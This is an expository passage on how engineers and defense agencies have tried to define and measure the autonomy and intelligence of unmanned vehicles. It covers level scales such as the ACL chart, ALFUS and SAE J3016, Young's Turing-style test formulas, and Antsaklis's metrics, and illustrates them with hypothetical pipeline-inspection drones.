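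There is still a practical argument for avoiding the word "intelligent". At the 2002 workshop where Clough presented his paper, Rong Gao and Lefteri Tsoukalas of Purdue University observed that engineers tend to call a machine intelligent if it handles exceptions properly, but stop calling a technology intelligent once it becomes familiar (*Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems*, NIST, 2002). The first aircraft autopilot was remarkable when it appeared in 1912, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent now. A scale of intelligence based on such impressions would drift over time, whereas a test of whether the autopilot can hold a course through a gust without help would give the same result now as it did then.

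Some official definitions merge autonomy and intelligence. Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Autonomy?* applies the word to machines that perform "tasks that normally require human intelligence", including image analysis. According to Fong's slides, the Defense Science Board defined artificial intelligence in nearly the same words in 2016. Under Sandia's definition, a program that labels aerial photographs would be autonomous even if an analyst had to request and check each label. The definition leaves out what a person does while the machine works, which is what most people use "autonomy" to describe.

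*An Introduction to Autonomous Control Systems* (Antsaklis, Passino and Wang, 1990) calls autonomy the objective and intelligent controllers "one way to achieve it". It bases this view on a ranking of controllers by sophistication. Simple feedback is enough for a simple machine whose behavior engineers understand well. Noisy measurements call for filters that estimate what the machine is really doing. If the machine's characteristics change a lot in use, engineers need adaptive control, which retunes itself. Intelligent control ranks highest and adds artificial intelligence methods such as planning and expert systems. Designers should move up the ranking only when simpler methods fail.

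A vehicle can also become more autonomous without better software. The airport's builders made the train's task easy by putting it on rails. NIST similarly notes that the design of a machine's "body" can reduce what the controller has to do. A drone with a cage around its propellers can bump into a branch and keep flying, so it has less need to detect every branch. Antsaklis concedes that higher autonomy "typically involves higher intelligence", presumably because designers can't always simplify the task.

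NASA's taxonomy also separates autonomy from artificial intelligence. Autonomy may use AI methods, but its purpose is not primarily to make a system "smart". Fong gives reasons for wanting autonomy that are unrelated to intelligence. For example, decisions may have to be made faster than messages can travel, or an onboard computer may have richer data than a spacecraft can send home. He illustrates autonomy with the Curiosity rover on Mars, which can drive from point to point using stereo cameras and an onboard path planner. He notes that most robotic space missions rely on automation.

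It makes sense to call intelligence a means to autonomy if "intelligence" refers to a family of techniques, as it does in the 1990 paper. An engineer can then compare a planner with a set of rails and choose the cheaper. The idea makes less sense if the word refers to an ability to act successfully in an uncertain environment, as it does for Albus. Acting that way is most of what an autonomous vehicle is for, so the ability is closer to autonomy itself than to a means of achieving it. Much of the disagreement between Clough, who dismissed intelligence, and the engineers who made it central comes from using the word in these two senses.

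### Survival and success as evidence

Blackburn reverses Antsaklis's order and holds that a machine has to be autonomous before it can be intelligent. He regards an autonomous machine as intelligent only to the degree that it can stay autonomous under adverse conditions. This follows from his view of autonomy as survival and his definition of intelligence as the set of processes that help a machine decide when to take in and spend energy. He calls intelligence "an exercise in economics".

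Legg and Hutter write that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. This counts against Blackburn's definition, because nearly everyone would agree with Clough that bacteria are stupid. Blackburn could reply that a single bacterium dies easily and only the population endures, but his definition would still rank a hardy beetle above a clever but delicate monkey.

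Part of the idea is still useful if we replace survival with the assigned job. Testers could thicken the smoke, add wind and disable a sensor to see how bad conditions can get before the drone needs help to finish. Blackburn would call the result a measure of intelligence, while Antsaklis would call the same result a measure of autonomy, because he holds that a system has a higher degree of autonomy if it can handle more uncertainty while pursuing the same goals.

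NIST's white paper, drafted by A. Meystel with other contributors, proposes that measuring intelligence can often be reduced to measuring how successfully a machine functions. It describes intelligence as a potential ability to solve a task in good time. This ability includes problem-solving, which the paper calls intellect, as well as sensing, organizing knowledge and turning decisions into actions. Strength in one of these may compensate for weakness in another, so a drone with a poor camera and an excellent planner might do as well as one with an excellent camera and a poor planner.

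But the same paper acknowledges that success also depends on influences that are random or impossible to measure. Testers can reduce the effect of luck by flying many missions, but separating the drone's contribution from the operator's is harder. If an operator corrects every bad decision, the drone will succeed on nearly every mission, mostly because of the operator. Success is therefore good evidence of a machine's intelligence only when testers know how much help it had.

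The white paper also describes an idea from the AI pioneer Allen Newell that would avoid part of this problem. Newell held that an ideal intelligence would use any knowledge it had whenever that knowledge was relevant to a goal. Purely reactive machines such as thermostats are at the bottom of the resulting scale, and machines that choose among many alternatives prepared in advance are above them. Testers could apply this to drone C. Its map of the smoke is useful for planning a detour, deciding when to turn back, and warning the drones behind it. If C uses the map only for detours, it can't apply that knowledge to its other goals, whoever is supervising it.

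### Scharre's three dimensions

Paul Scharre, a defense analyst and former US Army infantryman, thought the arguments about autonomy came from using one word for three things. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, named three dimensions:

- the human's role, which is the familiar choice between being in, on or out of the loop
- the complexity of the machine, from a tripwire to a robot that teaches itself to walk
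- the type of task or decision that the machine takes over

Scharre regards a machine's freedom from human control, its complexity, and the harm it can do as independent dimensions. A thermostat runs without supervision after its owner leaves the house, but it is a simple machine. A mine and a toaster are both simple and need no human input once activated, but the mine can do far more harm. Autonomy in the sense of a human's role, he writes, "is not about the intelligence of the machine". He also considers it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, drives by itself, but a person still chooses the destination.

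Scharre's scheme helps clarify these examples and definitions. Clough's bacteria and his daughter differ in both complexity and how much supervision they need. Sandia's definition describes the type of task, and Antsaklis's condition "without external intervention" describes the human's role. Scharre doubts it is worth reserving "autonomous" for machines with intelligence and free will, since people disagree about whether even humans have free will.

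The dimensions are independent in the sense that an engineer could build a machine with any combination of them. A mine, for example, is a simple machine that does a dangerous job with nobody supervising it. But many combinations would fail, as drone A would if nobody supervised it near the fires. If a company needs the vehicle to succeed, it can't choose all three dimensions freely, because a hard task in a changeable place needs either a capable machine or a person paying attention.

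Scharre more or less accepts this when he recommends aiming for "operationally-relevant autonomy", meaning enough autonomy to do a particular job. In 2015 he thought that undersea vehicles already had it, because they meet few obstacles, while ground vehicles did not yet have it for driving through cluttered places without communications, a difference that comes mostly from the surroundings.

### Gliders and drone B

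An underwater glider is a simple vehicle that can stay at sea for months, and for nearly all of that time nobody steers it, approves its decisions or watches it. It usually has no propeller. A pump changes its buoyancy so that it sinks and rises, and its wings convert some of that vertical motion into slow forward travel. It surfaces from time to time to fix its position by satellite, send its data and collect new instructions.

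The glider's software mostly has to keep a heading and a dive angle. This is enough because open water contains little to hit, and a glider that drifts off course can correct itself after its next satellite fix. The software probably has no response to swimming into a fishing net, and it would crash a drone in a forest within seconds. The glider is autonomous by Antsaklis's definition, for a modest goal and a narrow set of uncertainties, but it would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It is not autonomous by Blackburn's definition, because it can't recharge its battery and its operators can turn it off.

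Drone B, which has drone C's planner but must wait for approval, is the opposite case. Several of the definitions have trouble with it.

Blackburn's view implies that B is less intelligent than C, since B can't stay autonomous in adversity. Changing a single setting would then make the drone more intelligent without improving any of its decisions, which is hard to believe. Counting successes is also misleading, because B's record would depend on the operator and the radio even though its planner stayed the same. B finishes as many missions as C when the operator is attentive, but fewer when the radio link is broken.

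B also shows that Antsaklis's definition, which refers to a system's "capacity" to achieve goals by itself, is ambiguous. If capacity means what B's software could do with the setting changed, B is as autonomous as C, and the definition comes even closer to a definition of intelligence. If it means what B can do as the company has configured it, B is not autonomous when it needs a detour. Fong avoids the ambiguity by requiring both self-sufficiency and self-directedness, which Bradshaw and his colleagues distinguished. B has only self-sufficiency.

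The glider and drone B support Clough's claim that autonomy and intelligence are different, since each vehicle has a good deal of one and little of the other. But the Air Force wanted aircraft that could fly any conceivable mission without help, and neither vehicle could do that. B would need permission, and the glider would need a planner much more like B's. An Air Force program that measured only how long its aircraft flew unattended might rate an aerial version of the glider highly, and the glider's limits would not show until the first difficult mission.

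### Young's Turing test for aircraft

Larry Young's version of the Turing test combines intelligence and autonomy in one score. In *Feasibility of Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle "Intelligence"* (2007), he asked whether software could fly an aircraft so well on realistic missions that an expert would think a human pilot was flying it.

Young wanted a test of intelligence based on performance. He distinguished this from two other approaches, which he called mechanistic and emergent. The mechanistic approach estimates intelligence from features such as the number of sensors or lines of code. The emergent approach looks for complex behavior that nobody could predict from the machine's basic rules. He suggested leaving the question of whether machines really think to philosophers.

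The simplest version of the test works as follows. Experienced pilots and drone operators watch a random series of flying tasks, such as hovering, landing and turning toward a target. People fly half of the tasks and software flies the other half. The organizers remove any clues that would give the answer away. The reviewers then rate who or what seems to be in control of each task:

| Rating | Who seems to be flying |
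|---|---|
| 1 | A semi-autonomous system, with a human making some high-level decisions |
| 2 | A fully autonomous system |
| 3 | An inexperienced pilot |
| 4 | An experienced pilot |

Only the ratings for tasks that the software actually flew count toward its score. If T is the average of those ratings, λ is the aircraft's level of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, and a is a constant, the intelligence score I is:

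I = (1 + λ) × (a / 4) × T

Young illustrates the formula with a = 1.666, which gives a top score of about 10. Software with an average rating of 3 on an aircraft at level 5 would score 6 × 1.666 × 3/4, or about 7.5. With the same rating at level 3, it would score about 5.0.

A good aircraft can make mediocre software look better, and an aircraft that is hard to fly can make good software look worse. Two further versions try to correct for this with the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how hard an aircraft is to handle, from 1 for excellent to 10 for a major problem. In one version the reviewers first fly the aircraft themselves by remote control and rate its handling on each task. In the other they also rate a standard reference aircraft. The score becomes:

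I = (1 + λ) × (a / 4N) × (g / h) × Σ (Hᵢ × Tᵢ / Gᵢ)

N is the number of tasks, Hᵢ is the test aircraft's handling rating on task i, and Gᵢ is the reference aircraft's rating on the same task. The averages of Hᵢ and Gᵢ are h and g. If hovering rates 6 on the test aircraft and 3 on the reference aircraft, it gets twice the weight of a task on which the two handle equally well. Software therefore earns more credit for tasks that are harder on its own aircraft.

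Young's last version, the "fly-off", drops the guessing game. The autonomous system and human operators fly the same simulated missions, and the organizers calculate the average success of each, s_A for the autonomous system and s_P for the people. Using two more constants, c and d, the score is:

I = (1 + λ) × c × (1 − e^(−d × s_A / s_P))

The score rises as the software does better relative to human operators, then levels off. If d is 1, software that succeeds as often as they do gets 63% of the maximum for its level of autonomy, and software that succeeds twice as often gets 86%. Dividing one success rate by the other cancels out much of the effect of the aircraft. If both rates are low, the aircraft may be wrong for the mission. Young thought this version was the best of the four for complicated missions with a lot of uncertainty and decision-making.

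Another reason the fly-off is the most useful version is that it would reward software for flying much more precisely than any pilot. In the other versions, software that reviewers correctly identify as fully autonomous gets a rating of 2 out of 4, however well it flies. Young expected reviewers to identify it mostly by its faults, such as slowness, abrupt changes of position and poor awareness of hazards. But they might also identify it by its precision, which would then lower its rating.

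The proposal's main weakness is the factor (1 + λ), which appears in all four versions. Young included it because he assumed that a higher level of autonomy requires more intelligence for a successful mission. The assumption is often reasonable, but an underwater glider has a lot of autonomy and little intelligence. The formula also gives drones B and C different intelligence scores even if they run identical planners and earn identical ratings. And nobody could use these scores to test whether more autonomous aircraft tend to be more intelligent, because the formula raises the score of every aircraft with a higher level of autonomy.

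An evaluator can avoid this by leaving out the factor. The ratio s_A / s_P then compares the software's performance with people's, and the evaluator can report the operator's involvement beside it. Young already requires most of this, because the organizers have to check how much time the operator spends actively controlling the aircraft during the fly-off. If the operator has to step in more than the stated level allows, the organizers must either throw out at least some of the results or lower the level. Young took his levels from an earlier scale based on the workload of operators on the ground, and noted that Clough and other researchers had defined levels differently.

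## Measuring autonomy by levels

A level scale is an ordered list of numbered descriptions. An evaluator rates an aircraft by finding the description that fits it best and reporting its number. This is much cheaper than flying a series of test missions, and the answer fits on a briefing slide, as the Air Force required. But the rating is only as good as the descriptions, as Clough's group found when it tried somebody else's scale before writing its own.

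### Draper's three axes

Draper Laboratory developed its "3D Intelligence Space" with sponsorship from the Office of Naval Research. It rates a robot separately on three axes, each with four steps, which Clough reproduced:

| Step | Mobility control | Task planning | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or remote piloting only | None, or remote piloting only | None, or a sensor that only relays data |
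| 2 | An operator assists | Follows waypoints or features | Simple processing, such as tracking a template |
| 3 | Reaches a waypoint and carries out one command | Turns goals into actions | Matches data from one sensor against a model |
| 4 | Combines several actions | Several vehicles collaborate | Fuses data from several sensors |

Clough's group liked the axes because, unlike the Los Alamos survival scale, they concerned things that matter in operations. The three axes could also be drawn as a radar chart, which plots a system's scores as a shape, and management liked such charts. The group then plotted its existing test case, a neural network that controlled several aircraft at once. Clough calls the network simple, but it reached the top of all three axes.

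The top steps of Draper's scale were too easy to reach because they describe having an ability, however basic. A program that combines data from two sensors gets the same score as one that combines data from twenty, and any software that lets two aircraft work together reaches the top of the planning axis. As a result, a controller that Clough considered simple was at the top of the scale, and no better controller could score higher.

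### The first ACL chart

A team of researchers, program managers and contractors' experts wrote the first Autonomous Control Levels (ACL) chart, keeping the idea of three axes and adding more steps. The axes were perception, decision making, and communication and cooperation. The team first set the ends of the scale, with a remotely piloted aircraft at the bottom and a human at the top. Clough writes that the hard part was filling in the levels between.

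On this chart, an aircraft moves up by improving in several ways at once, including how well it assesses its own faults. The group wrote the steps in this ability as questions the aircraft should be able to answer: whether it has a problem (level 2), how serious the problem is (level 3), and whether it can continue anyway (level 4). At level 5 it can also predict some failures.

Supervision also decreases as the level rises. At level 3, people on the ground work out a new route and send it up. At level 5 the aircraft plans its own new route, which its supervisor accepts or rejects. At level 6 the aircraft assumes its plan is accepted unless the supervisor rejects it. By level 8 the supervisor can only recall the aircraft or give it a new overall goal, and at level 9 the aircraft can operate without supervision. Aircraft at higher levels can also fly closer to others. Those at the lowest levels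 need miles of separation, those at level 4 need hundreds of yards, and those at level 5 need less than a hundred.

The new chart distinguished the test controller from better ones, but Clough lists two remaining faults. The levels covered only tactics, so they could not describe aircraft able to use strategic knowledge to get strategic results. The third axis also mixed cooperation with communication, which is one way of cooperating.

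### The OODA version

The final chart replaced the three axes with the four steps of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), following Bob Smith's suggestion to measure the software the way one would measure a pilot. The group had to give up its radar charts, but Clough thought the finer distinctions were worth the loss.

The most informative part of the final chart is what people assign to the aircraft at each level:

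| Level | What people assign | What the aircraft works out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every control input | Nothing |
| 1 | A preprogrammed mission, with plans for aborting it | How to stay on the programmed course |
| 2 | Preprogrammed plans, or new ones sent from the ground | Which plan suits its condition |
| 3 | A tactical plan | Whether it is still fit to carry on |
| 4 | A tactical plan and rules of engagement | A new flight path when something happens |
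| 5 | A tactical plan for a group | A path that suits present and predicted conditions |
| 6 | Tactical goals for a group | Flight paths coordinated across the group |
| 7 | Tactical goals for a group | Each aircraft's own tasks |
| 8 | Strategic goals for a group | The group's tactics, including targets of opportunity |
| 9 | Strategic goals for a group | Each aircraft's own tactical goals |
| 10 | Very little | Potentially everything |

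The assignments become more general as the level rises. Clough's example at level 8 is an order to "go SCUD hunting", meaning to find and attack mobile missile launchers without being told where they are. For the pipeline company, the assignment at level 1 is a list of waypoints, and at level 4 it is a plan for photographing the pipe. At level 8 it would be more like an order to keep the pipeline in good condition.

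The chart therefore shows how far up the goal hierarchy software makes the decisions instead of people. Up to level 9, someone outside the aircraft supplies the goal or the plan. Only a level 10 aircraft, described as "capable of total independence", might have purposes of its own.

### What the Pentagon did with the numbers

The Pentagon adopted the ACL chart quickly. Its *UAV Roadmap 2000*, published in April 2001, rated Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, between levels 2 and 3. The Navy aimed to demonstrate level 7 by 2008, and the Air Force aimed for level 6 by 2007 and level 8 by 2013.

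Global Hawk rated low on the ACL chart because people had planned where it would go, and the chart gives few marks for carrying out somebody else's plan, even with nobody touching the controls. According to the *UAS Roadmap 2005*, the aircraft had shown that it could operate completely autonomously from takeoff until it finished rolling after landing. A scale based only on how much help an aircraft needs in flight would have put it near the top.

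The *UAV Roadmap 2002* plotted Global Hawk, Predator and Pioneer, an older reconnaissance drone, on the same ten levels as several planned combat aircraft. Predator is hard to place from the wording of Clough's chart because it fits two levels. It was the only US military drone in service whose ground station had a stick and rudder pedals, and when a pilot used them the aircraft was at level 0. If the radio link failed, it followed a preprogrammed route, which is level 1.

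Ratings also depended on the version of the chart. An aircraft that replans its route in response to an event is at level 5 on the first chart and level 4 on the final one. Someone who compared ratings from 2001 and 2003 without checking the version could wrongly conclude that an aircraft had become less autonomous.

Clough reported that, after one budget cycle, managers accepted the chart as their tool for measuring program goals. His group used it to show how each program would raise the level on each part of the OODA loop, so they kept the four columns separate. The roadmap gave Global Hawk a single rating, so a reader could not tell whether the aircraft was weaker at observing or at deciding.

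Other users found the chart too complicated. Young, Yetter and Guynn, in *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, explain that a NASA program for long flights at high altitude considered the ACL levels too many and too nuanced for science missions. It adopted a scale from 0 to 5, which Young also used for λ in his Turing test formulas. The main criterion is "hands-on time", the share of a pilot's attention needed to operate the aircraft safely:

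| Level | Description | Hands-on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote controlled | 100% |
| 1 | Simple automation | 80% |
| 2 | Remotely operated | 50% |
| 3 | Highly automated or semi-autonomous | 20% |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Under 5% |
| 5 | Collaborative operations | Up to 100% for the whole group |

This is easier to check than the ACL chart, because testers can time how long the pilot attends to the aircraft. But an aircraft in a level 5 group can need more attention than a level 4 aircraft. Each aircraft in the collaborating group needs to be only at level 3, so one pilot could supervise five of them, with each taking 20% of the pilot's attention. That is at least four times as much as a level 4 aircraft needs.

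### ALFUS and its three axes

NIST tried to solve the problem for all unmanned vehicles. In 2003 it held the first workshop on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), with more than 20 military and civilian government organizations. By the end of 2007 the working group had met 17 times.

ALFUS defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyze, communicate, plan, decide and act in order to achieve its goals "as assigned". These goals ultimately come from people, so the definition avoids Clough's trouble with free will. But NIST held that a scale should not consider only human involvement, which is what most people mean by levels of autonomy. A washing machine needs no help during a cycle, and nobody would call it highly autonomous for that. The working group therefore rated three things:

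- mission complexity, which includes the number of subtasks, the amount of collaboration and how much planning the vehicle does during the mission
- environmental complexity, which includes terrain, weather, obstacles and how quickly they change
- human independence, which includes the operator's share of the mission time and of the planning

The group first called the result the level of autonomy and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability". It kept "autonomy level" for human independence alone and treated the other two axes as context.

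One proposal for measuring environmental complexity divides the number of choices open to a vehicle by the number that would meet its objectives. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If a drone could leave its position in 36 directions and only nine avoid smoke, the ratio is 4. If no direction works, the ratio is infinite. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, but the tunnel is much harder to get through, so NIST added a rating for how tightly the vehicle fits.

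To combine scores, evaluators break a mission into subtasks, score each one on every relevant metric, and average the scores using weights. They then average the subtasks to get a score for the task above, and so on up to the mission. In NIST's example, a vehicle on a reconnaissance mission has to move to a position at a safe distance from its target. This subtask scores 6 on one metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2:

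(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The weights in the example add up to 2.2, but NIST divides by 2, so the result is slightly too high. A true weighted average would be about 7.1. With NIST's method, two perfect scores of 10 would give 11 on a scale that ends at 10. The working group had not decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and for the time being it recommended using only weights of zero and one.

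Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. A vehicle that is very good at tactics but can barely see would get a middling average, even though it could not carry out any complicated mission. NIST suggested using the lower of the two scores in such cases.

NIST allowed evaluators to average the three axes into one number but considered that number oversimplified. In its example, three vehicles score (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and human independence. Each vehicle's scores add up to 15, but the second might do a simple job almost unaided, while the third does a hard job in an easy environment. NIST left open whether the total is meaningful.

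### Why an ALFUS score needs a mission and a setting

People often asked the working group whether a fully autonomous ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous unmanned vehicle. The two might tie at the top of the human independence axis, although their missions and surroundings are very different. NIST concluded that an autonomy level means little without this context, and that comparing vehicles from different programs might not be feasible.

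Physical differences between vehicles make the comparison harder. A large ground vehicle can cross wider ditches than a small one but can't cross some narrow bridges that the small one can, so which is more capable depends on the route. Anyone who quotes an ALFUS score therefore has to say what the vehicle was doing and where. Antsaklis similarly calls a system autonomous only with respect to particular goals and uncertainties.

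### The pipeline drones on both scales

The table gives approximate levels for the drones photographing the pipeline on a day with light smoke. It assumes that B and C can also detect and work around most of their own faults, as ACL level 4 requires, and it leaves out the military items on the chart. Human independence has two columns because NIST's reference levels describe both how much time the operator spends on the vehicle and what the operator supplies.

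| Drone | ACL, final chart | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence, by operator's time | Human independence, by operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows a fixed plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B, asks before each detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| C, takes its own detours | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

The ACL chart puts both B and C at level 4, because both plan a new path on board and that level doesn't specify who approves it. The chart's first version did specify who approves the path, and would have put B at level 5. C goes beyond level 5 in supervision, but level 6 also requires coordination with other aircraft.

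C can't rise above level 4 on the final chart by itself, however good its planner, because levels 5 to 9 all involve plans or goals for a group. The company could raise the whole fleet to level 5 or 6 by having the drones share their smoke maps and plan their flights together, without making any of them better at finding a way round smoke.

ALFUS separates B from C, but only in the last column. The two measures of human independence disagree because NIST's reference levels assume that an operator who makes more decisions also spends more time on the vehicle. At level 4, the operator approves decisions and is busy for 36% to 65% of the mission. B's operator also approves decisions, but might spend two minutes of a 100-minute flight doing so. A's operator supplied every waypoint before takeoff and does nothing afterwards. Averaging the two columns gives 5.5 for A and 7 for B, but a buyer could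 not learn from either number that A has no planner or that B has to wait for permission.

The ratings would change in other settings. If the company sent C to inspect power lines in a forest in high wind, evaluators would have to score it again, and it might need much more help. Neither scale has a sensible way to rate drone D's ability to drop an assigned goal.

### What a level leaves out

A single level doesn't show an aircraft's properties separately, as the drones and Global Hawk illustrate. This matters because engineers develop the properties separately, so an aircraft can get better fault detection without better planning or less supervision. A laboratory could spend years on fault detection, and its aircraft would stay at the same level if it had no route planner. The laboratory could also raise the level by changing a setting.

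The levels are also ranked, like finishing places in a race, but the steps between them have no fixed size. Clough's group drew the distances between levels as increasing exponentially, to represent how much harder each step was technically. This was an estimate, since nobody had measured the difficulty. NIST similarly wrote that the differences between levels may not be constant, and that some participants wanted a logarithmic scale.

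This undermines any arithmetic with levels. If going from 7 to 8 is as hard as going from 1 to 7, then level 7 is not halfway between 6 and 8. The averages in ALFUS and the factor (1 + λ) in Young's intelligence scores both assume equal steps. Counting levels up from Global Hawk's rating of 2 to 3 also couldn't show how hard it would be to reach the Navy's target of level 7 by 2008, because the last few steps could have been harder than all the earlier ones together.

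A higher level is not necessarily better, though people tend to assume it is, especially when a roadmap sets target dates for reaching higher levels. The pipeline company may do best with drone A on most days, because it is cheap, predictable and easy to test. Over a town, B may be better than C. NASA's researchers treated the right amount of autonomy as an open question for each mission. Young and colleagues asked when developing autonomous systems would cost more than paying people to operate the aircraft, and whether too much autonomy could do harm.

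### The proposal to abandon levels

The most prominent official criticism of levels of autonomy came from the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board reviewed many of the studies of levels that the Defense Department had paid for, found them "not particularly helpful" to designers, and recommended that the department abandon levels.

The board thought that levels focused attention on the computer, when designers should be thinking about how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected to the implication that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. An aircraft may do some things alone while a person controls others, so it can be at several levels at once. Drone C keeps itself stable and picks its own route, but an operator may aim its camera by hand if the company wants a close look at a suspected leak.

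According to the board, using levels as a plan for development had produced aircraft with specific functions instead of an overall ability to cope. This approach had also required more staff and training than the services could sustain, and had created new ways to fail, some of which had led to deaths from friendly fire.

Instead of a scale of levels, the board proposed that designers examine each system in three ways. First, they consider who needs help: the person operating the vehicle or its sensors, the leader of a team of vehicles, or the commander of the mission. Second, they consider how the division of work might need to change during the mission, because the best division at takeoff may be wrong when the weather changes or a new target appears. Third, they consider five trade-offs, such as whether a system should perform as well as possible in expected conditions or cope better with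 surprises.

The pipeline company could use this approach to decide how its drones should respond to smoke. The drone operator needs a detour within seconds, the team leader needs to know which sections won't be photographed and whether another drone can cover them, and the manager needs to know whether to postpone the inspection. A company focused only on raising its drones' autonomy level might perfect the detours but leave the team leader to work out the gaps in coverage by hand.

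Some of the board's criticisms apply more to the ACL chart than to ALFUS. In ALFUS, NIST had already separated three axes and distinguished a vehicle's nominal level from its level at a given moment, which can change during a mission. The board's alternative is a set of questions that helps in designing a system but doesn't measure autonomy. A manager who could fund only one of two research programs couldn't use it to find out which had made more progress, and Clough's group had to provide a way to do that.

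A year later Bradshaw and his colleagues took up the same argument in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The first myth is that autonomy has only one dimension, and the second is that levels of autonomy are a useful scientific basis for roadmaps. They also reject the idea that a machine can simply substitute for a person, because when a machine takes over a task, the person's remaining work changes. If the company replaces drone B with drone C, its operator no longer judges each detour before the drone flies it, but has to notice a bad detour while it is happening. This may be harder, and drone C's higher level on a chart doesn't show it.

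### The case for a shorthand

Supporters of levels value them mostly for communication, since a general choosing between programs can't read the specifications of every flight controller. Clough wrote that the ACL chart gave his laboratory common ground with other agencies, universities and industry, and a clearer picture of where each program fitted. Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that strategic planners, engineers and the people who fight still lacked a common framework for talking about autonomy, and that this would lead to mistrust and miscommunication.

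The Defense Science Board's main objection concerned design, so both sides could be right. A level can be a convenient label for an aircraft already described in detail. It becomes misleading when people average it or use it to set targets or predict how a mission will go. NIST's working group took a similar view of its own framework, in which the summary levels were for stating requirements and communicating, and the detailed metrics were for building and testing.

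Much of the benefit may come from a shared vocabulary, which doesn't require a number. According to NIST, several other standards for unmanned systems had cited or adopted the ALFUS vocabulary by 2008, when the working group was still arguing about weights.

The main rules for drones and weapons in 2026, the Pentagon's weapons directive and EU drone law, each use a single test based on operator intervention rather than a scale of levels. Level scales for aircraft are still used in teaching. For example, RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* describes a scale of pilot authority from 0, where the pilot has full authority, to 5.

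Levels remain in official use for road vehicles. SAE's standard J3016 defines six, from 0 to 5, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, refers to them in its crash-reporting order, amended in 2025. The order covers cars with Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises, and cars with more automation. The SAE levels describe fewer properties than the ACL chart does, mainly who is driving, who takes over if something goes wrong, and whether the system works everywhere. A shuttle confined to one street and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4, so a level still leaves out a good deal about what a vehicle can do.

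## Measuring autonomy by mission success and operator interventions

Evaluators can assign an aircraft an autonomy level by comparing it with a written description, or they can fly it, record what happens and calculate a score. The second method is closer to Clough's original question of how well an aircraft does a task unaided. The same vehicles can rank differently depending on whether evaluators record goals achieved, minutes without operator attention or requests for help.

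### Goals multiplied by uncertainties

Antsaklis, who calls a system autonomous only with respect to particular goals and uncertainties, also wrote his definition formally. The system must achieve all the goals in a set, G, whatever it meets from a set of uncertainties, U, and without outside help. A second system has more autonomy if it achieves the same goals under more uncertainties, or more goals under the same ones. Antsaklis combines the two comparisons in a formula:

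L = M_G × M_U

L is the level of autonomy, M_G is a measure of the goals, and M_U is a measure of the uncertainties under which the system achieves them. M_G should reflect the number, importance and complexity of the goals, and M_U the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties. Only relevant uncertainties count, so the interior design of an aircraft's cabin, for example, doesn't matter to its autopilot unless it changes the aircraft's weight.

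Cruise control illustrates the two measures. A basic version holds a set speed unless the road gets too steep. A version that detects a hill ahead and shifts gear early achieves the same goal on more roads, so M_U rises. If the system also keeps a safe distance from the car in front, it achieves another goal, so M_G rises. Multiplying the measures makes sense because a machine with many goals but no ability to cope with surprises should score close to zero, whereas adding them would give it a good score.

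One vehicle can have a different product, M_G × M_U, in different conditions. Suppose drone C can do three kinds of inspection in calm weather (M_G = 3, M_U = 2), two in smoke (M_G = 2, M_U = 4), and in a storm can only get home (M_G = 1, M_U = 7). The products are 6, 8 and 7, and Antsaklis would take the largest, 8, as the drone's maximum level. He also calls M_G performance and M_U robustness, and notes that at a fixed level more of one means less of the other. This follows from the arithmetic, but he offers no measurements showing that a real machine's product stays fixed as conditions change.

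The formula's result also depends on how the evaluator divides the mission into goals. Suppose an evaluator gives one point per goal. Drone C has one goal, to photograph the 40 km pipeline, and the evaluator rates the uncertainties at 4, so L = 1 × 4 = 4. If a colleague describes the same assignment as two goals, photographing the northern 20 km and the southern 20 km, L = 2 × 4 = 8, although C flies the same route and brings back the same pictures. Treating every kilometer as a goal would give L = 160.

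Antsaklis requires M_G to reflect importance, which suggests a fix. The evaluator can give the whole mission one point and divide it among the subgoals, so that each half of the pipeline is worth 0.5 and the level stays at 4. But someone then has to decide how much each subgoal matters, for instance whether bringing the drone back matters as much as taking the pictures. To compare a pipeline drone with a mine-hunting submersible, the same person would have to rate the importance of both missions on one scale.

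M_U is also hard to measure. Antsaklis proposes entropy, a mathematical measure of unpredictability, as one way to calculate it. If smoke blocks one pipeline on 40% of days, whether it is blocked on a given day has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If smoke blocks another on 90% of days, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because an observer can nearly always guess right. Yet drone A, which turns back at smoke, would fail far more often on the second pipeline. Entropy therefore misses the difficulty of conditions that are predictable but still hard for a vehicle to handle.

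### Dividing by interventions

A second version of the formula uses help from outside instead of uncertainty. When an operator intervenes, the system has less uncertainty to handle by itself. Antsaklis therefore assumes that the measure of needed interventions, M_I, is the inverse of M_U, so that M_I × M_U = 1. The formula becomes:

L = M_G / M_I

His example is a home thermostat. With a simple one, residents change the setting whenever they go out, come home or go to bed. A smart thermostat uses occupancy sensors and a model of when people feel comfortable to achieve the same goal with fewer interventions, so it has a higher level of autonomy.

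Interventions look easier to count than uncertainties, but the numbers still depend on the scale. Antsaklis applies both versions to the six SAE levels for road vehicles, with the same goal throughout, which is to drive as well as a person under any normal road conditions. He sets M_G at 10 and assigns the other values himself. For interventions he tries two scales. One is the exact inverse of M_U and gives the same levels. The other falls in even steps:

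| SAE level | M_U | Level from uncertainties | M_I, in even steps | Level from interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.7 |
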